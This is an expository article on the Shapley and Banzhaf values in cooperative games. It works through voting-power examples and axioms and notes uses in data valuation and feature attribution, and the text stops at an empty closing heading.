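# Shapley, Banzhaf and mean-field values as attributions for players in a cooperative game

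## Coalitional games and marginal contributions

Cooperative game theory studies what a set of players can achieve together and what each of them should get for it. Economists developed it for problems such as dividing a joint profit. Political scientists use it to measure influence in voting bodies, and machine-learning researchers have recently used it to find which inputs or training examples a model's output depends on. All three groups want an attribution, which is a rule that gives each player in a game one score. The best-known attributions are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value.

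A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S, where a coalition is any subset of the players. This number might be the profit the coalition's members could make on their own, or 1 if their votes carry a motion and 0 if they don't. The coalitions include the full group N and the empty coalition ∅, for which v(∅) = 0. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, so a game with 20 players is a list of 1,048,576 numbers. The description omits everything else about the players, including who moves when and who knows what. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents this as the point of the approach, since predictions that rest on such details can change whenever the details do.

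Reducing a million numbers to 20 loses almost all the information, but people do it because they have to deal with players one at a time. Business partners who made a profit together need one payment each. A new council member may want to know what the seat is worth before anyone proposes a motion. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, similarly describe a value as an advance opinion of what taking part is worth to a player.

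In machine learning, the players can be training examples, input features or AI agents. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) treats each training example as a player and defines v(S) as the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the examples in S. The scores can then guide payments to data suppliers or the search for bad examples. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats a model's input features as players and shows that a family of explanation methods, few of them described in terms of game theory, allocate credit in such a game. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) scores AI agents that work as a team and exchange messages.

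v is much harder to determine in some of these cases than in others. A parliament's rules determine v for every coalition. For training data, computing each v(S) generally requires training another model. For a team of agents, it requires rerunning the job without some of them. Jiang and colleagues object that these reruns are resource-intensive and noisy, and that the same subset of agents can produce different results when they act in a different order. If order matters that much, v(S) has no single value. Attribution rules take v as given, so even a sensible rule produces bad scores from a bad v.

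### Marginal contributions and swings

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in value when i joins. In an n-player game, each player has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other players. These can differ greatly, as when a player holds a spare key that is useful only to coalitions without the original.

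A game is monotone if adding players never lowers v, that is, if v(S) ≤ v(T) whenever S is a subset of T. Marginal contributions are then never negative. Voting rules are normally monotone, since an extra yes vote should not defeat a proposal. Games whose players are training examples often aren't. The classifier in Zhang and colleagues' paper labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training examples. For a single test point, v(S) is 1 if the examples in S produce the right label and 0 otherwise. They prove that, with two possible labels, adding an example with that label never makes a right prediction wrong, and adding an example with the other label never makes a wrong prediction right. The marginal contributions of an example with the other label are therefore all 0 or −1.

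Much of the theory developed around simple games, which are monotone games where v takes only the values 0 and 1 and the full group gets 1. A coalition S is winning if v(S) = 1 and losing otherwise. Every marginal contribution is therefore 0 or 1. Player i's contribution is 1 when a coalition loses without i and wins with i, which is called a swing for i. The term "swing" is standard in work on voting power, such as *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*.

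The most familiar simple games are weighted voting games, written [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. Each voter i has a weight wᵢ, and a coalition wins if its members' weights add up to at least the quota q. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) opens with a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them win and nobody wins alone, so the member with 15% is in the same position as the member with 48%. Writing the same game as [2; 1, 1, 1] is less misleading because the equal weights reflect the members' equal positions.

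A player with positive weight can even have no influence. The six founding members of the European Economic Community voted under [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1], where the 1 belonged to Luxembourg. The Mathematics Democracy Institute counts ten swings each for France, Germany and Italy, six each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and none for Luxembourg. Because all the other weights are even, the other five countries could never cast exactly 11 votes, the only total that Luxembourg's single vote would have raised to the quota of 12. Serrano gives a similar example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold 1 each. With 51 votes needed for a majority, the 5-seat party contributes exactly as much as either 46-seat party, and the 1-seat parties contribute nothing.

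Some voting rules can be written as weighted games even though they are not stated in terms of weights. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Napel notes that, if abstentions are ignored, this is a weighted game with quota 39 in which each permanent member has weight 7 and each of the other ten members has weight 1. The five permanent members and any four others have a total weight of exactly 39, while all the members except one permanent member have a total of only 38.

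Other voting rules can't be reproduced by any set of weights. Napel shows this with a rule for six voters under which {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} win while {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} lose. The two winning coalitions together contain each voter once, as do the two losing ones, so both pairs would have the same total weight. With a quota of q, that total would have to be both at least 2q and less than 2q, which is impossible. The qualified majority rule of the Council of the EU and the US federal legislative process also have no such weights. For these bodies, there are no weights to use even as a crude measure of influence, but swings can still be counted.

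### A game with three voters

The running example is a weighted voting game small enough to write out in full. Player A has 2 votes, B and C have 1 each, and a proposal needs 3 votes to pass, which is written [3; 2, 1, 1]. The game could represent a firm where one shareholder owns half the stock, two others own a quarter each, and decisions require more than half the stock. The last three columns of the table give each player's marginal contribution to the coalition in that row. A dash means the player is already in the coalition.

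| Coalition S | Votes | v(S) | A joins | B joins | C joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| {B} | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| {C} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| {A, B} | 3 | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| {A, C} | 3 | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| {B, C} | 2 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| {A, B, C} | 4 | 1 | – | – | – |

A's marginal contributions to ∅, {B}, {C} and {B, C} are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so A has three swings. B and C each have one swing, {A}. Nothing passes without A, but A needs B or C to complete a majority. Once one of them has joined A, the other adds nothing.

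### Why one marginal contribution is not enough

The obvious shortcut is to use only each player's marginal contribution to the group of all the others. This method, called leave-one-out, gives player i the score v(N) − v(N without i), the drop in value when i alone leaves the full group. Much of its appeal is that it takes only n + 1 values of v.

In the A-B-C game, leave-one-out gives A a score of 1 and B and C scores of 0, because {A, C} still wins without B and {A, B} still wins without C. But B and C can each decide an outcome. If A supports a proposal and C opposes it, B's vote decides whether it passes. Leave-one-out would give the same score of 0 to a fourth player D with no votes, even though D has no swings and B does.

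The zeros that leave-one-out gives B and C can be defended as the outcome of bargaining over a prize. B and C would compete to be A's partner, and A and C could break any deal that gave B a share by striking a better one between themselves. Economists call the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on the core, and in this game the core contains only the division in which A takes everything. This defence does not work for Napel's 48-37-15 council, where every pair wins. Leave-one-out gives all three members 0, as if none of them had any influence over the council's decisions, but Serrano shows that the core of this two-out-of-three game is empty.

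Leave-one-out can give no credit to players who are substitutes for each other. Suppose v is 1 for either of two players alone and also 1 for the pair. Removing one player leaves the value at 1, so both score 0, even though removing both reduces the value to 0. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes this point about language models. If two internal representations play the same critical role in a prediction and the model needs only one, leave-one-out scores both at zero.

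Training sets often contain many near-copies, so this problem arises in practice. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a toy example with eight points in several clusters, where leave-one-out gives a non-zero score only to the one point that has a cluster to itself. In a two-dimensional example from Zhang and colleagues, only three training points have non-zero leave-one-out scores, and duplicating every point reduces those scores to zero. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the general result in an idealised model where training points fall into groups and any one point from a group contributes as much as the whole group. If every group has at least two members, every point's leave-one-out score is exactly 0, however much the whole dataset is worth. Real points are rarely perfect substitutes for each other, so actual scores will tend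 to be small rather than zero, but small scores that differ mostly by noise are not much better for ranking.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often substitutes hide a dependence. In long documents the same fact often appears in two places, such as a chart and the sentence that describes it. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, covered the place that annotators had marked as the source, and then covered every copy of the fact they had found. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked source was covered but failed when all the copies were. Those answers depended on the fact, even though they did not need the marked source. The samples are small, 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers picked cases in which a copy was always present, so the figures show the size of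 the problem only where duplicates exist. In a separate audit of one benchmark, they found a copy outside the marked source for about a fifth of the questions.

Leave-one-out can also give the players too much credit in total. If a proposal passes only when all three voters agree, removing any one of them defeats it, so each voter scores 1 and the scores add up to 3, which is three times the value of the full group. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to show that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the value of the full group.

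Scoring each player by their marginal contribution to the empty coalition, which is what they achieve alone, is no better. In the A-B-C game, this gives everyone 0, even A, without whom nothing passes. Choosing any other single coalition would be just as arbitrary.

An attribution built on marginal contributions needs a weight for each coalition a player could join. Naudot and colleagues interpret these weights as an assumption about which coalitions are likely to form or are relevant to the question. The Shapley and Banzhaf values differ only in these weights. In the A-B-C game, suppose that the weights on the four coalitions a player could join add up to 1. Then B's score is the weight on {A}, B's only swing, and A's score is 1 minus the weight on the empty coalition. Leave-one-out puts all of B's weight on {A, C}, where B adds nothing.

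## The Shapley value

The Shapley value weights each coalition by how often a player would find it already assembled if everyone joined in random order. Lloyd Shapley wanted players to be able to evaluate the prospect of playing a game as they would any other uncertain prospect. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), he set out three axioms for such an evaluation and proved that only one attribution satisfies them.

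### Arrival orders and coalition weights

Suppose the players arrive one at a time, with all n! orders equally likely, and each gets credit for their marginal contribution to the group already there. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all the orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it this way. The A-B-C game has six orders:

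| Order of arrival | A's credit | B's credit | C's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

There is a shorter way to calculate this, because a player's credit depends on who has already arrived and not on the order in which they came. Take a coalition S of s players that doesn't include i. The members of S can arrive in s! different orders, i comes next, and the other n − s − 1 players can follow in (n − s − 1)! orders. So i finds exactly the members of S present in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! orders. Grouping the orders by S gives the coalition formula:

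φᵢ(v) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ(v) is player i's Shapley value, and the sum runs over every coalition S without i. Kurz and Napel (2018) point out in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* that this version is more efficient, since it has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms instead of n!. For 20 players, that means 524,288 coalitions instead of about 2.4 quintillion orders.

In the A-B-C game, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. A has swings at {B}, {C} and {B, C}, so A's value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. B's only swing is at {A}, so B's value is 1/6.

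The weights on all coalitions of a given size add up to 1/n, because i is equally likely to arrive first, second or in any other position. So if there are many coalitions of that size, each gets little weight. With 20 players, the empty coalition and the coalition of all 19 others each have a weight of 1/20. The 92,378 coalitions of nine others have a total weight of 1/20, or about 1 in 1.8 million each. The leave-one-out score, which uses only the coalition of all the others, therefore has as much weight in the Shapley value as those 92,378 marginal contributions combined.

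Shapley's 1967 paper finds the value of a landlord who owns a field that n − 1 peasants can work. If k peasants can produce a crop worth f(k) on the field, the landlord adds f(k) by joining after k of them. The landlord is equally likely to join at each position, so the landlord's value is the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1). The peasants share the rest of the crop equally. When each peasant adds the same amount, the landlord gets half the crop. When one peasant can do all the work, the landlord gets (n − 1)/n of it. With two peasants, this last case is the A-B-C game.

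Shapley notes that under pure competition each peasant would earn only what the last labourer adds, which is the leave-one-out score and is zero when one peasant is enough. He justifies giving the peasants something with another example, a market in which a left and a right glove sell for $1 as a pair and single gloves are worthless. With eight right gloves and seven left ones, the competitive price of a right glove is zero, but the Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 34 cents. These owners could agree to keep two right gloves off the market, which would make right gloves scarcer than left ones. B and C could likewise agree to deal with A only as a pair. The Shapley value includes some credit for such possibilities, but it is not a prediction that anyone will use them.

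### The probability of being the pivotal voter

In a simple game, exactly one voter in each order of arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. That voter is pivotal, and a voter's Shapley value is the probability of being pivotal when all orders are equally likely. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed this probability as a measure of power, now called the Shapley–Shubik index. They wanted to help designers of legislatures, who have to choose a voting rule before they know what the votes will be about. On the council with shares of 48%, 37% and 15%, each member has an index of 1/3, whereas leave-one-out gave each of them 0.

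In this story every voter eventually joins, so everyone supports the proposal, an assumption that Luce and Raiffa criticised in 1957. The index doesn't depend on this assumption. A voter can also be pivotal by casting the "no" that makes a majority impossible. If all three voters in the A-B-C game vote no, A casts the deciding vote in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, which gives the same 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

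Kurz and Napel study a model in which each possible set of yes voters has a fixed probability and voters are called in random order. The pivot is the voter whose vote settles the result. They prove that the pivot probabilities equal the Shapley value in every game if and only if the votes are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a set of yes voters depends only on how many voters are in it. Exchangeable votes can be correlated, as when a popular proposal makes everyone more likely to vote yes. But if A and B are allies who usually vote together against C, the set {A, B} is more likely than {A, C}, and the pivot probabilities differ from the Shapley value in some games. Such alliances are common in real parliaments, so the index describes a parliament's voting rules better than its politics.

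### Shapley's axioms and why only one value satisfies them

Modern accounts usually list four axioms where Shapley had three, because he combined efficiency and the null-player condition in one.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get the same score.
- Null player: if all of a player's marginal contributions are 0, the player's score is 0.
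- Additivity: for any two games v and w with the same players, each player's score in v + w is the sum of their scores in v and w. The game v + w gives each coalition S the number v(S) + w(S).

The Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. In any order of arrival, the first player's credit takes the total from 0 to the value of that player alone, the second player's credit takes it to the value of the first two together, and so on up to v(N). Since the credits add up to v(N) in every order, their averages do too, which proves efficiency. The other three axioms follow directly from the coalition formula.

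The argument that no other attribution satisfies the axioms starts with unanimity games. In the unanimity game on a coalition T, written u_T, a coalition has value 1 if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. If T has m members, the axioms determine every player's score. Players outside T are null players and get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, which add up to 1 by efficiency, and each member gets 1/m. If the value is c instead of 1, each member gets c/m by the same argument.

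Every game is a sum of unanimity games multiplied by suitable numbers. Abe and Nakada (2021), in *Potentials and Solutions of Cooperative Games*, give the formula for the multiplier c_T on u_T:

c_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R), summed over the non-empty coalitions R contained in T

The multiplier c_T is the value of T minus the multipliers of all its smaller subsets. For a pair, it is the value of the pair minus the values of the two players alone. By additivity, each player's score in any game must then be the sum of c_T/|T| over the coalitions T that contain the player. The Shapley value satisfies the axioms, so it must equal this sum.

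The A-B-C game is u_AB + u_AC − u_ABC. Without the last term, the full group would have a value of 2 instead of 1. A's score is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B and C each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

### Young's condition on marginal contributions

None of these axioms says that scores should be averages of marginal contributions. de Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, call the appearance of marginal contributions in the answer a surprise, and credit the economist H. Peyton Young with explaining it. Young replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with a single condition, usually called marginality. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, states it in a form equivalent to this:

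If two games v and w have the same players, and v(S with i) − v(S) = w(S with i) − w(S) for every coalition S that does not contain player i, then i has the same score in both games.

A player's score must therefore be a function of only that player's 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions. The function need not be an average, or even linear. An attribution violates marginality if some player has the same marginal contributions in two games but different scores.

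Young proved that the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality. In his 1985 article, he assumes a stronger condition than marginality, that a player's score never falls when none of their marginal contributions falls. But in the 1982 working paper that preceded it, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, he observes that the proof needs only marginality.

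The A-B-C game shows how the proof works. Removing u_AC from the game leaves u_AB − u_ABC. B has no effect in u_AC, so B's marginal contributions, and therefore B's score, stay the same. C has no effect in u_AB, so removing that too leaves C's score in the smaller game unchanged. In what remains, −u_ABC, the three players are interchangeable and the total is −1, so C gets −1/3. The full group's value in u_AB − u_ABC is 0, so A and B split 1/3 equally, and B's score is 1/6. By symmetry, C's score in the original game is also 1/6, and by efficiency A gets the remaining 2/3. The general proof repeats these steps, removing unanimity games until the only players left to score are interchangeable.

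Marginality is a demanding condition. Suppose A finds a way to earn 10 alone, on top of everything in the A-B-C game. The total rises from 1 to 11, but B's marginal contributions don't change, so B still gets 1/6. Anyone who thinks colleagues should share in each other's good fortune will reject this. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) uses a weaker condition, which requires B's score to stay the same only when B's marginal contributions and v(N) both do. Equal division of v(N) satisfies this version but not Young's. The paper still arrives at the Shapley value, except in two-player games, by adding efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and a requirement that no coalition's members gain in total when the coalition's own value falls and nothing else changes.

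The theorem also relies on v(S) being a single number. A cartel has no such single value if its profit depends on whether its rivals cooperate with each other. De Clippel and Serrano show that in games like this, a natural extension of marginality, combined with efficiency and equal treatment, allows infinitely many attributions, some of which aren't additive.

### Arguments about the axioms

Symmetry is hard to dispute if v is all that anyone knows about the players, but often people know more. Two business partners may be interchangeable in v although one works twice the hours, and two parties with equal numbers of seats may differ in how easily they find allies. Shapley and Shubik deliberately leave out such differences because they are evaluating the rules. Hart mentions weighted Shapley values as an alternative for those who want to drop symmetry.

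The null-player axiom rules out equal division, which satisfies the other three axioms. The axiom seems right for measuring influence, because a voter whose vote can never matter has none. People apply it less strictly when dividing money. When de Clippel and Rozen asked impartial people to divide rewards in a small set of games, the choices tended to fall between equal division and the Shapley value, and such divisions give null players something.

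Additivity has attracted more doubt. Basteck and Huettner call it technically desirable but arguably less appealing normatively than the other axioms. The case for it is clearest when the same partners run two unrelated businesses, since their pay shouldn't depend on whether they keep one set of accounts or two. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy on a test set is an average of games, one for each test point, so additivity makes a training example's overall score the average of its scores on those points.

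But the axiom applies to every pair of games, including pairs that nobody would ever play together, and it is not obvious why the scores in one should constrain the scores in the other. Hart justifies the axiom by replacing the sum with an average. If a coin toss will decide which of two games the players face, the value of a player's position before the toss is the average of its values in the two games. This argument fits Shapley's original purpose of evaluating a prospect. It is less persuasive when scores are meant to measure responsibility for something that has already happened, because then there is no coin toss to evaluate.

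Additivity also fails to constrain a voting index defined only for simple games, because the sum of two simple games gives the full group a value of 2 and so is never a simple game. Shapley and Shubik argue instead that if a committee system has two strictly independent parts, its power distribution should match the results of evaluating each part separately. Later theorists replaced additivity with a condition on two combined games, both of which are simple. A coalition wins in the first if it wins in either original game, and in the second only if it wins in both.

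The case for the Shapley value doesn't depend on additivity, since Young's theorem doesn't use it. Basteck and Huettner also replace additivity, with a condition that limits manipulation. In their example, a company advertises through search, display and email, and v(S) is the conversion score of the channels in S. Suppose the search and email managers credit email alone with 12 points that the two channels earned together, without changing what display adds to any coalition. Email's Shapley value rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so the pair gains nothing. But if the managers can also make display's contribution to email look 12 points smaller, the pair gains 2. With three or more players, the only efficient and symmetric rule that also prevents this kind of manipulation is equal division.

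Hart and Mas-Colell characterised the Shapley value using only the game at hand and the smaller games obtained by removing players. They apply leave-one-out to a different function, called the potential, which they define so that the scores always add up to the value of the group. In the A-B-C game, the potential is 2/3 for the full group, 1/2 for {A, B} and {A, C}, and 0 for every other coalition. Removing A lowers it by 2/3, and removing B or C lowers it by 1/6. The efficiency requirement alone determines the potential, up to a constant that doesn't affect the scores, so anyone who accepts this approach can dispute only that requirement.

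Efficiency is necessary when dividing a fixed sum of money, because otherwise the shares add up to more or less than the sum. De Clippel and Serrano distinguish two justifications for it. The first is that separate groups can never achieve more apart than together, so forming the full group wastes nothing. The second is that the full group has to form for some outside reason. The first often fails for training data, where removing mislabelled examples can improve a classifier. The second still applies if the aim is to account for the accuracy of a model already trained on all the data.

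In voting, whether the scores should add up to 1 depends on what they measure. If the winners divide a prize, such as ministerial posts, it makes sense for their shares to add up to 1. The pivot probabilities also add up to 1, because each roll call has one pivotal voter. But a voter may want to know how often changing their own vote would change the result. When A and B vote yes and C votes no, either A or B could defeat the proposal by switching. When all three vote no, nobody could change the result alone. Since the number of decisive voters varies from one vote to the next, there is no fixed total to share out, and the Banzhaf value drops the requirement for a fixed total.

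## The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions, in which every coalition the player could join counts equally. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such coalitions, so player i's Banzhaf value is

βᵢ(v) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum again runs over every coalition S without i. If each of the other players tosses a fair coin and joins on heads, all these coalitions are equally likely, and βᵢ(v) is the expected change when i joins whoever has turned up. In a simple game, a voter's Banzhaf value is therefore the probability that their vote decides the outcome when everyone else votes by coin toss.

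In the A-B-C game, A has a swing at three of the four coalitions it could join, and B and C each have a swing at one. The Banzhaf values of A, B and C are therefore 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4. Dividing each by this total gives the normalised Banzhaf values, 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which are close to the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The weights differ much more in large games. Coin tosses rarely produce a nearly empty or nearly full coalition, so most of the weight in the Banzhaf value is on medium-sized coalitions. With 20 players, the coalitions of nine other players together have about 18% of the weight in the Banzhaf value and 5% in the Shapley value. The coalition of all 19 other players, which is the only one leave-one-out uses, has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley value and 1/524,288 in the Banzhaf value.

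### A measure invented several times

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed the measure in 1946, when the United Nations was new. He wanted to know how much voting power nations of different sizes should have in a world assembly. He measured a voter's power by how far their chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when the others vote at random. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) point out in *Voting Power Measurement* that this is half the Banzhaf value, β. A voter is always on the winning side when they are decisive, and half the time when they aren't, so their chance of success is β + (1 − β)/2, or 1/2 + β/2. In the A-B-C game, this chance is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B and C. Even Luxembourg, which had no swings in the original European Economic Community, would have been on the winning side in 32 of the 64 possible votes.

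Writers on voting power overlooked Penrose's work for decades. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at the same count in 1965. The US Supreme Court had ruled that people's votes should be as nearly equal in worth as possible, and Banzhaf argued against using weighted votes in legislatures to meet this requirement. He counted the combinations of votes in which each legislator could change the outcome. At first he denied assuming anything about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption he had no reason to count them all equally. By 1968 he was calling the combinations equally likely.

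The sociologist James Coleman, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's articles, also counted each set of voters once, whatever the order of voting. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), which appeared in a book in 1971, distinguishes a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. Power to prevent is the probability that the member is decisive given that the proposal passes, and power to initiate is the same probability given that it fails. In the A-B-C game, A's power to prevent is 1, because nothing passes without A, and its power to initiate is 3/5. For B, they are 1/3 and 1/5. Coleman also measured the whole body's power to act, which is 3/8 here because three of the eight coalitions win.

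A has three times B's score on both of Coleman's member measures, so scaling either set of scores to add up to 1 gives the normalised Banzhaf values. Felsenthal and Machover think this overlap helped to persuade later writers that Coleman had merely repeated Banzhaf. But scaling removes the difference between A's complete power to block action and its more limited power to initiate it.

In *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, Owen (1975) extended the Banzhaf measure from votes to games with any values and obtained it as a derivative of a single function of the game. Four years later, in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley derived it from axioms and identified equivalent theories in fields from sociology to electrical engineering.

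### Merging two players in place of efficiency

For simple games, Dubey and Shapley kept symmetry, the null-player axiom and the condition on two combined games that replaces additivity. Adding efficiency to these gives the Shapley–Shubik index. Dubey and Shapley instead required the scores to sum to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the Banzhaf value. Napel admits that this scaling is artificial. It is hard to see why anyone would require that total unless they had already decided to count swings.

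*An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) uses a condition that is more appealing in its own right. Lehrer kept three axioms that hold for all semivalues, which are averages of marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. He then added a merging axiom, which requires that if two players merge into one who brings both players' contributions to any coalition, the merged player's score equals the sum of the two original scores.

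If B and C merge in the A-B-C game, two players remain and a proposal needs both. The merged player has a swing when A is present and none when A is absent, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2, the sum of B's and C's earlier values of 1/4 each. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but B and C together had only 1/3 before, so merging raises their joint Shapley value and lowers A's. Merging can also lower the joint Shapley value of the players who merge. If a proposal needs all three voters, any two of them have a joint Shapley value of 2/3, which falls to 1/2 when they merge.

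The Banzhaf value passes this test because it weights all coalitions equally. When the merged player joins a coalition S, it contributes as much as i and j would in total by joining one after the other, in either order. Averaging the two orders credits i with half its contribution to S and half its contribution to S with j. Coin tosses give these two contributions the same equal weights, because j is present half the time, whichever other players are present.

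The merging axiom also comes close to determining the value by itself. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, restate a result of Lehrer's that needs only one other condition. In a two-player game, each player must get what they can achieve alone plus half of whatever the pair gains by cooperating. The A-B-C game shows why this is enough:

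- If B and C merge, they and A need each other and split 1 equally, so B's and C's original scores add up to 1/2.
- If A and B merge, they win without C, so A's and B's scores add up to 1.
- If A and C merge, they win without B, so A's and C's scores add up to 1.

The only scores that fit are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. In a larger game, each merger reduces the number of players by one, so repeating the argument determines every score.

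Other theorists looked for the shortest list of axioms that characterizes the Banzhaf value. Nowak (1997), in *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, used merging, symmetry, Young's marginality condition and the dummy-player axiom, under which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount. The list resembles Young's for the Shapley value, with merging in place of efficiency. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, proved that merging and the dummy-player axiom are enough, and that symmetry follows from them.

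The axiom fixes the joint score of the two players who merge, but other players' scores can change. For example, A's Banzhaf value falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when B and C merge. For the same reason, the axiom doesn't extend to three players merging at once. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover's *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), the separate Banzhaf values of France, Germany and Belgium in the original European Economic Community add up to 0.8125, but as a single bloc they would have had 0.75. If France and Germany merge first, they keep their joint 0.625, but Belgium's value falls from 0.1875 to 0.125 before it joins them.

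Analysts who group a model's input features face the same problem. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across different groupings, because each grouping creates a new game.

### Outcomes that need many players at once

Suppose a proposal passes only if all m players agree. A player's vote then changes the outcome only if the other m − 1 players all agree. If each decides by a fair coin flip, this happens with probability 2^(1−m), which is each player's Banzhaf value. With ten players, each value is 1/512, and the values sum to 10/512, or about 0.02. The Shapley values are 1/10 each and sum to 1.

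Casajus and Takeng write both values in terms of the multipliers c_T on the unanimity games u_T that make up a game. The Shapley value gives each member of T a score of c_T/|T|, while the Banzhaf value gives each member c_T/2^(|T|−1). The two values differ only in this divisor. The A-B-C game is u_AB + u_AC − u_ABC, so A's Banzhaf value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The Shapley and Banzhaf divisors are the same for coalitions of one or two players, so the two values agree in any game where players interact only in pairs, however many players there are. For coalitions of three the divisors are 3 and 4, and for coalitions of ten they are 10 and 512.

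Whether such a steep discount makes sense depends on what the value is meant to measure. If ten people vote by coin toss under a unanimity rule, one person's vote changes the outcome only when the other nine all vote yes, so 1/512 is a fair measure of each person's influence. It is an odd measure of credit for the parts of a machine that works only when all ten are present. Their Banzhaf values would add up to about 2% of the machine's value.

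The total can also be far above 1. When 101 voters decide by simple majority, each has a probability of about 0.08 of breaking a tie among the other 100, so their Banzhaf values add up to about 8.

### What normalising breaks

Normalising makes the scores sum to 1 in all these cases. Within a game whose original total is positive, it preserves the players' ranking and the ratios between their scores. But a normalised score is no longer the probability that a player is decisive, and it loses two of the Banzhaf value's desirable properties.

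One of these is additivity. Suppose A, B and C make half their decisions under the rule [3; 2, 1, 1] and the other half by simple majority with one vote each. A's raw values are 3/4 and 1/2, so A's overall probability of being decisive is 5/8. A's normalised values are 3/5 and 1/3, which average about 0.467, but normalising the overall values gives A 5/11, or about 0.455. The results differ because simple majority produces more swings in total, so it has more weight when the raw values are combined before normalising. Similarly, a training example's normalised score on a whole test set may not equal the average of its normalised scores on the individual test points.

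The merging property fails too. B and C have a joint normalised value of 2/5, which rises to 1/2 when they merge. A voter can also appear to lose power by taking over someone else's vote. Felsenthal and Machover's example is the game [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], in which the largest voter annexes one of the single votes to make [11; 7, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The largest voter's normalised value falls from 11/23 (0.478) to 17/36 (0.472), although its raw value rises from 33/64 to 34/64, a gain equal to the annexed voter's raw value. The normalised value falls because the merger doubles the raw value of each of the four remaining small voters.

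In 1995, working from a more complicated example, Felsenthal and Machover concluded that cases of this kind disqualified the normalised index and that the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable measure of voting power. They reversed their position three years later, having realised that a smaller share of a larger total need not mean less power. Critics of power indices made a similar mistake in a debate about the EU, when they asked why four Mediterranean governments would ever vote as a bloc if doing so reduced their normalised total. In raw terms, the bloc would have had 0.355, while its members' separate values summed to 0.325.

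Comparisons between voting rules are just as unsafe. Under [3; 1, 1, 1, 0], the first voter has a raw value of 1/4 and a normalised value of 1/3. If the fourth voter is given a vote, any three of the four can pass a proposal. This raises the first voter's raw value to 3/8 but lowers the normalised value to 1/4.

Normalising can fail in games that aren't monotone. If one player adds 1 to every coalition it joins and another subtracts 1, their Banzhaf values add up to 0, so normalising would mean dividing by zero. If the total is negative, dividing by it reverses the ranking.

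### A share of a prize or influence over the outcome

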